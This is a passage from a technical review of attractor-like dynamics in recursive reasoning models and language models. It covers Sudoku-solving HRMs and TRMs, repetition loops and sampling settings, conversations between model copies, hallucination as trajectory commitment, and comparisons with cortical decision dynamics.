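Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, checked the assumption in a trained HRM. On hard Sudokus, the model kept the right answer once it had found it, but on very easy ones, with only one row or even one cell missing, it did so only about 75% of the time. The training set had contained only hard puzzles. Adding partly solved versions of these puzzles fixed the problem and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

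In some failed runs the state wandered, but in others it also came to rest, at a grid that broke the rules. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu found both a correct and an incorrect resting point and started the model from many places on a plane containing the two. The state consistently moved to the closer one. When it started near the incorrect point, it stayed there for many passes or until the end of the run.

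If the state later leaves such a point, the point must be a saddle or a slow point rather than a true attractor, because the HRM's updates contain no randomness that could push the state out. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, found such saddles in several looped models. Runs that converged slowly had lingered near saddles that corresponded to almost correct answers, such as a dead end in a maze or a Sudoku with a repeated digit. On hard puzzles, tiny changes in the starting state could greatly change how long the model took, even when it reached the same answer.

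Lai and colleagues also watched these saddles form during training. They taught a small looped transformer to solve eight equations with eight unknowns, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, which allowed 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the model settled smoothly at one of many stable fixed points, most of them wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points became unstable, and runs began to pass by them on the way to the correct one. The model improved by losing attractors, although it then settled less directly.

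Ren and Liu worked around the traps by running the HRM on nine equivalent versions of each Sudoku and taking a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. They made these versions by swapping digits, for instance turning every 1 into a 2 and every 2 into a 1, because the HRM processes the resulting puzzles differently. Adding the easier training puzzles and votes from ten saved versions of the model raised accuracy to 96.9%. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) uses random noise to similar effect.

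### Whether settling predicts a correct answer

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran TRMs on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. A TRM with attention had solved 59.2% of the puzzles at least once by step 16 and 87.5% by step 512. It eventually solved 283 of the 408 puzzles it had not solved by step 16, so most of the apparent failures were unfinished runs.

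The size of the state's change per step distinguished finished from unfinished runs very well. At step 16, the reasoning state typically changed by 2.5% per step if the model had already solved the puzzle, and by 76% if it was going to solve it later. The answer state made an unusually large jump at the step that produced the solution, and then the movement fell sharply. Of the 875 puzzles the model solved, 859 stayed solved throughout, and the other 16 were correct again by step 512. In puzzles that remained unsolved, the state typically never settled, whereas it did settle in some of the HRM's failures.

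Krishna and colleagues then used the Jacobian to test how stable the solved states were. At step 512, a small push along the direction in which the state was moving typically shrank to about 0.3 of its size in one step in solved runs, but doubled in unsolved runs. Even in solved states, a push in some direction always grew, typically by a factor of about 27. These states could still be attractors, because a push can grow at first and then die out, as in the model of the mouse motor cortex. In the TRM with attention, these pushes disappeared within 16 steps. They lasted longer in a version with MLPs instead of attention, so its solved states may not be attractors in the strict sense.

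*Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to use movement as a sign of convergence. If every update in a basin multiplies the state's distance from the fixed point by at most L, where L < 1, then a state that moves by m in one update is at most m/(1 − L) from the fixed point. For example, if L = 0.9 and the state moves by 0.01, it is at most 0.1 away.

The calculation also applies to a fixed point with the wrong answer. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) reports wrong answers that persisted while the state barely moved and correct answers that appeared while it was still moving. The model in *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) also settled on a stable but wrong grid for a few Sudokus. The paper proposes restarting the model whenever the finished grid breaks the rules. That check is easy for Sudoku because a program can test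 a grid without knowing the solution, but most questions put to a language model have no such test.

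## Feeding generated text back into the model

Most language models pass each token through their layers only once, but when they generate text, each new token becomes part of the input for the next step. Because the weights stay the same, generation applies the same function repeatedly, a condition for attractors that the path through the layers does not meet. The comparison with attractors is still imperfect because the state, which is the whole text so far, keeps growing, and most steps include a random choice.

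### A state that grows

Besides the text, the program usually keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Unless a researcher alters an activation, the text determines the contents of the cache, so either can serve as the state. An alteration can persist in the cache while the text stays the same.

The text stops growing once it fills the context window, the longest text the model can process, because the program then drops the oldest token for each new one. From then on, an earlier state can recur. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. A Markov chain is a system whose next state depends only on its present state and chance. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 14 possible texts, of which 8 fill the window. The model passes through the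 shorter texts once and then moves among the 8 full ones. GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible steps between full windows.

If the program always takes the most likely token, each full window determines the next. The number of windows is finite, so from any starting text a window must eventually recur, and the text then repeats in a cycle forever. That cycle could be longer than any text anyone will ever generate.

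Random sampling removes these separate end points. Because the model gives every token a nonzero probability, a long enough run can lead from any full window to any other. Zekri and colleagues prove that, as the run continues, the probabilities of the different windows converge to a single distribution that does not depend on the prompt.

How soon the distribution converges depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.988 and 0.012. In a tiny model with a window of three tokens, Zekri and colleagues found that the distribution converged after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not converged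 after a million steps.

Real texts end long before this point, so what matters is how long a text stays in one region. If the chance of leaving is 1% per step, the text stays for 100 steps on average. If the chance is one in a million, the text will probably end before it leaves. With sampling, a language model's "attractors" are regions that a text can leave, but with low probability at each step. They resemble the token clusters in Geshkovski and colleagues' theory, which also dissolve eventually.

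### Repetition loops

The most familiar example is a repetition loop, in which a model writes the same line again and again until it reaches the length limit. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculate how hard such a loop is to leave. As long as the loop continues, the text is known in advance, so a single run over the repeated text gives the probability of every token in it. If Qⱼ is the probability of completing the j-th further repetition, then

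P(at least m more repetitions) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

Suppose the line has ten tokens. If each has a probability of 0.99, Q is 0.90 and the loop lasts for about nine more repetitions on average. If each has a probability of 0.9999, the loop lasts for about a thousand.

Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probability of continuing the repetition rose steeply over the first few repeats and then, in most models, more slowly. After 200 repeats, the chance of breaking out of it at a typical token ranged from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 65 million across the models.

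Many programs also use *top-p* sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, the program discards every alternative, and the text cannot leave the loop at that step. With this setting, 71% to 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions measured, compared with none without it.

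This difference matters less in practice than one might expect. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured texts such as tables and lists, 360 times each. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 texts from Qwen3-4B and 54 from Llama 3.1 8B looped until the limit of 3,000 tokens. At temperature 0.6 without any such cut-off, 53 and 40 still did, although an exit was always open. Chen and Wang also prove that a loop with an open exit can last forever if the chance of leaving falls fast enough. If it were 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, the loop would have a 58% chance of never ending. (This assumes an unlimited context window, which no real model has.)

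Changing the update rule can remove these loops without retraining the model. A common method, DRY, lowers the score of any token that would extend a verbatim repetition. But it restarts its count at line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so its penalty stays limited for loops made of short lines. Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, the number that kept looping until they reached the length limit fell from 150 to 0.

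Almost any sentence can become a loop, so the repeated pattern comes from the text itself, whereas Hopfield's network stores a fixed set of patterns in its weights. Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts this explanation with the idea that models repeat themselves because their training text does. The two explanations are compatible, since repetition in the training text also affects how induction heads develop.

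Neither explanation accounts for why a model starts repeating itself partway through solving a problem. Pipis, Garg and colleagues studied this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), using problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned from, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

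Their explanation is that the small model has not learned the difficult steps well. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the small model can't tell the correct step from four others, it divides the 70% among all five, 14% each. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most likely choice, so at temperature 0 the model always picks it.

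In one example, Pipis and colleagues took the small model's text from just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it, also at temperature 0. The larger model made progress and did not loop, so the same text can lead one model into a loop but not another. Raising the temperature mostly stopped the small model's loops, but its answers remained much longer than the larger model's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that randomness helps a model leave a loop but does not correct what the model failed to learn.

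### Conversations between models

Generated text can also settle into a theme or style without repeating itself word for word. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on tests of the model, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given almost no instructions. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or near-silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it arose without intentional training for it.

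The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations, an average of 96 times in each. Emoji use varied much more. The most common emoji appeared in 65.5% of the conversations. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5%, though one conversation contained it 2,725 times.

These conversations are weak evidence of an attractor because they all began in much the same way, with open-ended prompts and two copies of one model. A better test is to start conversations in different ways. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns, including one that began with plans for a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases. Quite different conversations can therefore lead to this state, though most did not in that time. When the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after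 about seven turns, before the spiritual phase.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, mention the possible explanation that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. In the neuron x' = tanh(2x), a small positive value likewise doubles at first and then levels off. If this explanation is right, models with different tendencies should reach different end states.

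Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in seven models. Two copies of each model, one in favour and one against, debated each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. A separate program converted every reply into a vector of 384 numbers, and the researchers subtracted the topic's average. The conversations started in the same region and then separated by model. The pattern remained when both copies had neutral roles, and selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them with three random seeds.

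Their numerical measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies. Ko and Geiping report that every model scores above 1 and conclude that the groups are separate. But the average squared distance between two groups always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. No score can therefore be below 1, and two groups with the same centre and the same spread score 2. Four of the eight scores are below 2. (The eighth belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, which took part only in shorter conversations with itself.)

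When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than those from their separate self-debates. The change ranged from 68.0% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 1.3% further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model had moved along the line from its own end point to its partner's. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way on average and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%, so they describe Haiku as a strong attractor and GPT-4.1 nano as easily influenced.

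Random variation could produce much of this movement. Three unrelated points in hundreds of dimensions are all about equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Measured against the line joining two corners, the third is halfway along and 0.87 of the line's length away. A model's final reply could therefore appear to have moved halfway to its partner's end point even if the partner had no influence. The reported averages are around these values, from 0.27 to 0.67 along the line and from 0.73 to 0.89 away from it. Random variation could also explain part of the difference between models, because a model whose replies vary more from run to run would seem easier to move.

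However, chance alone would not bring the two models' replies closer together, so the 23.6% is better evidence of influence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more when they debated Haiku than when they debated a copy of themselves, which also suggests influence. The debates therefore give good evidence that models influence each other's style and weaker evidence that each has an attractor of a certain strength, but all of this evidence concerns the models' text, not their activations.

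### Whether a wrong answer is a basin

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for basins in the activations. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Akarlar gave 61 prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B and sampled 20 continuations of each at temperature 0.7. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct answers and at least two false ones. For example, it sometimes completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with Naypyidaw, the right answer, and sometimes with Yangon.

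The correct and false runs usually separated at the first generated token. One would expect this from the text alone, because once it includes "Yangon", the model goes on to describe Yangon, whether or not its activations are in a basin.

In the main experiment, Akarlar replaced the last token's activation at one layer, one step into the answer, with the activation from another run of the same prompt. Akarlar ran 24 trials at each of the 28 layers, three for each of eight prompts. At the most effective layer, an activation from a false run turned a correct answer false in 87.5% of trials, while an activation from a correct run corrected a false answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that false answers have a deep basin, which is easy to enter and hard to leave.

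The asymmetry does not require basins. When Akarlar simply sampled the prompts again without replacing anything, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. If a replacement did nothing except make the model answer afresh, it would rarely turn a false answer into a correct one and would usually do the reverse. Averaging the results over all 28 layers supports this simpler explanation:

| Original answer | Activation from | Correct afterwards | False afterwards | Neither |
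|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | a correct run | 16% | 67% | 17% |
| Correct | a false run | 15% | 68% | 17% |

The outcomes are almost the same in both rows, although the runs started with opposite answers and received opposite activations. On average, neither the original answer nor the new activation made much difference.

The two headline figures are also the highest of 28 results, each based on only 24 trials. If every layer's true success rate equaled the average, the best layer would still be expected to reach about 31% for repairs and 87% for spoiled answers by chance. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory for a similar reason.

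Akarlar put activations from one false run into another, which led to a correct answer in 12.5% of trials, but did not do the same with two correct runs. That control could separate the explanations. If the answer usually stayed correct, the content of the activation would matter. If it usually became false, the replacement would only be making the model answer again.

Akarlar also found that the activations at the end of the prompt predict how often the model hallucinates, with a correlation of 0.78 at the best layer. This correlation reflects the type of prompt more than a basin of attraction, because prompts about invented people and places produced many false answers and simple retrieval questions produced few. Among only the prompts about invented people and places, the correlation was −0.05.

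### Small changes in a chain of thought

If a model always takes the most likely token instead of sampling at random, two runs differ only if something has disturbed one of them. Jaca and colleagues used this method with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They added tiny random changes to the prompt's vectors and compared the resulting chains of thought, the intermediate steps the model writes before its answer.

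In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, the texts separated quickly because every later step depended on a different text.

Choosing a token works like rounding a number. If the two best tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.9, a change of 0.01 doesn't affect which one is chosen. But the cache still contains the change, which may reverse the order of two closer scores at a later step.

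To test whether attention carries the change forward, Jaca and colleagues limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. The runs never separated with a limit of one token, but separated almost at once with a very small limit. With an intermediate limit, they again stayed together, because the altered prompt moved out of range after the model had written enough identical tokens. With a large limit, the prompt stayed in range and the runs separated after a delay. The recovery at intermediate limits illustrates Khona and Fiete's warning about feedforward connections, because the disturbance disappears once the model can no longer attend to its source, without needing an attractor to pull the state back.

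Jaca and colleagues also marked every pair of moments at which the last layer's activations were similar. The marks formed many short diagonal lines, whereas a text that had settled into an exact cycle would give long ones. They also formed blocks, where the activations stayed in one region for a while before moving abruptly, often when the topic changed. The researchers compare this with chaotic systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example from the study of weather.

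The comparison is only partly justified. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially while the trajectory stays within bounds. The distances here grew in jumps, and exponential curves usually fitted them poorly. Short diagonals could also come from repeated phrases, and the researchers saw grid-like patterns when the model wrote lists. They also stress that one token's vector is not the whole state. The experiment does establish that a chain of thought doesn't reliably return to its course after a small disturbance.

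### A comparison with the cortex

If cortex and language models settle on decisions in the same way, their activity should change similarly once a decision is made. Thornhill (2026), in *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, compared the two with a linear model:

next state = A × state + B × input + noise

The preprint measures how much of the variation in the next state the input explains, and how much additional variation the present state explains.

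| System | Explained by input | Additional share from its own state |
|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex | 10% | 73% |
| Monkey entorhinal cortex | 0.2% | 24% |
| Five language models | 48% to 56% | 26% to 33% |

By this measure, activity in the cortex depends mainly on the cortex's own state, and activity in the language models depends mainly on their input, but the result changes with how the input is described. For the brain recordings, Thornhill used two numbers based on the task, such as the value of an offered reward. For the language models, Thornhill used eight numbers derived from the token vectors. Only two of the models allowed a comparison using two input numbers instead of eight. In those models, the share explained by input fell from 56% and 58% to 19% and 20%, and their own state became the larger influence. The original difference remained when Thornhill used eight numbers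 for both the brain recordings and the language models, but the two sets of numbers are not equivalent because one describes a reward and the other describes text.

Thornhill then looked for a sign of commitment to a decision in recordings from rats that judged which side had produced more clicks. The largest eigenvalue of A rose from about 0.90 to 0.93 after the rat had apparently made up its mind. Disturbances then faded more slowly, as one would expect if the cortex holds the decision with persistent activity. The typical rise was only 0.016, but the eigenvalue rose in 75 of 115 sessions.

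To look for the same effect in generation, Thornhill had the language models complete short statements and compared the eigenvalue before and after the answer. None of the 54 tests found a significant rise. This is very weak evidence against a rise, because the confidence intervals were between 0.5 and 2.9 wide, and even the narrowest was about 30 times the size of the typical rise in the rats. The method is also unreliable when the input depends on the state, as it does in generation, where the input is the model's own previous token. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* states that the tests could neither detect nor exclude an effect of the size seen in rats. The tests also used short answers, after which the model had no reason to hold a decision, and did not include long chains of thought.

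Whether the model receives outside input after the prompt depends on what counts as its state. If the state includes the generated text, a model that always takes the most likely token receives none, so the loop is fully autonomous. If the state includes only the activations, the same model receives a new input at every step.

Because the animals and the language models did different tasks, Thornhill also trained small recurrent and feedforward networks, including a transformer in the feedforward group, to the same accuracy on a version of the rats' task. The eigenvalue rose more in the recurrent group, most clearly when the networks had to wait before answering. With the wait, it rose more in all three recurrent designs than in any of the three feedforward ones. Without the wait, this was true of only one recurrent design. None of these networks fed generated text back to themselves, so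 the result supports a difference between recurrent and feedforward networks but does not show what feeding text back adds.
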